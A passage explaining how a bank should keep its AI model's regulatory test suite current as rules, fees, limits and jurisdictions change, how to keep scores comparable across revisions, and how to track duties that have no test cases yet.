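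If the regulation changes, testers can search for its number to find every case to review. If the bank moves its disputes department, they can search for the old address to find the cases that now send customers to the wrong place. If the bank stops requiring written confirmation, the notice is no longer necessary, so the correct behaviour in these cases changes.

If one assistant serves several countries, its tests must reflect each country's rules. A bank could reuse the cash machine conversation in Britain or Malaysia, but it would need different rule cards. Regulation E would not apply in either country, and Malaysia's RM250 authentication rule would not apply in an American case.

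The kind of requirement determines who has to approve a change. A manager may drop a step that exists only in the bank's own procedures, but a lawyer has to approve a change to a legal duty. Guidance also needs a date, even though it is not binding. A bank that based a test case on the FCA's October examples should have reviewed it after the update six weeks later, on 1 December.

The date of a test conversation determines which fee the assistant should use. Suppose a fee rises from $10 to $12 on 1 January. In a conversation set in December, the reference answer of $10 remains correct, but the case no longer tests whether the assistant knows the current fee. The bank can move the conversation to January and change the answer to $12, or keep both versions to test whether the assistant applies the right fee to an older transaction.

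If the suite takes its fees and limits from a single table, as τ-Banking does, fees are easy to update. Changing a limit needs more care because it can reverse the correct result of a test. If the daily cash limit rises from $500 to $600, the assistant should approve a $510 request that it previously should have refused. An expert should confirm that no other rule still forbids the request.

Each revision also makes scores harder to compare. If a new assistant passes 90% of the revised suite and its predecessor passed 85% of the old one, the score may have risen because the cases became easier. The bank can run the old assistant on the revised suite as well, excluding cases that test duties introduced after that assistant was built. It should also keep the old suite and its results so it can show an examiner which rules it tested before launch.

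Searching the test cases by rule finds only cases that someone has already written. When a new duty comes into force, no existing case will refer to it, and the suite's score will not fall. The bank therefore needs a separate list of all the duties that apply to its assistant, with the number of test cases for each, so that a new duty appears with a count of zero.
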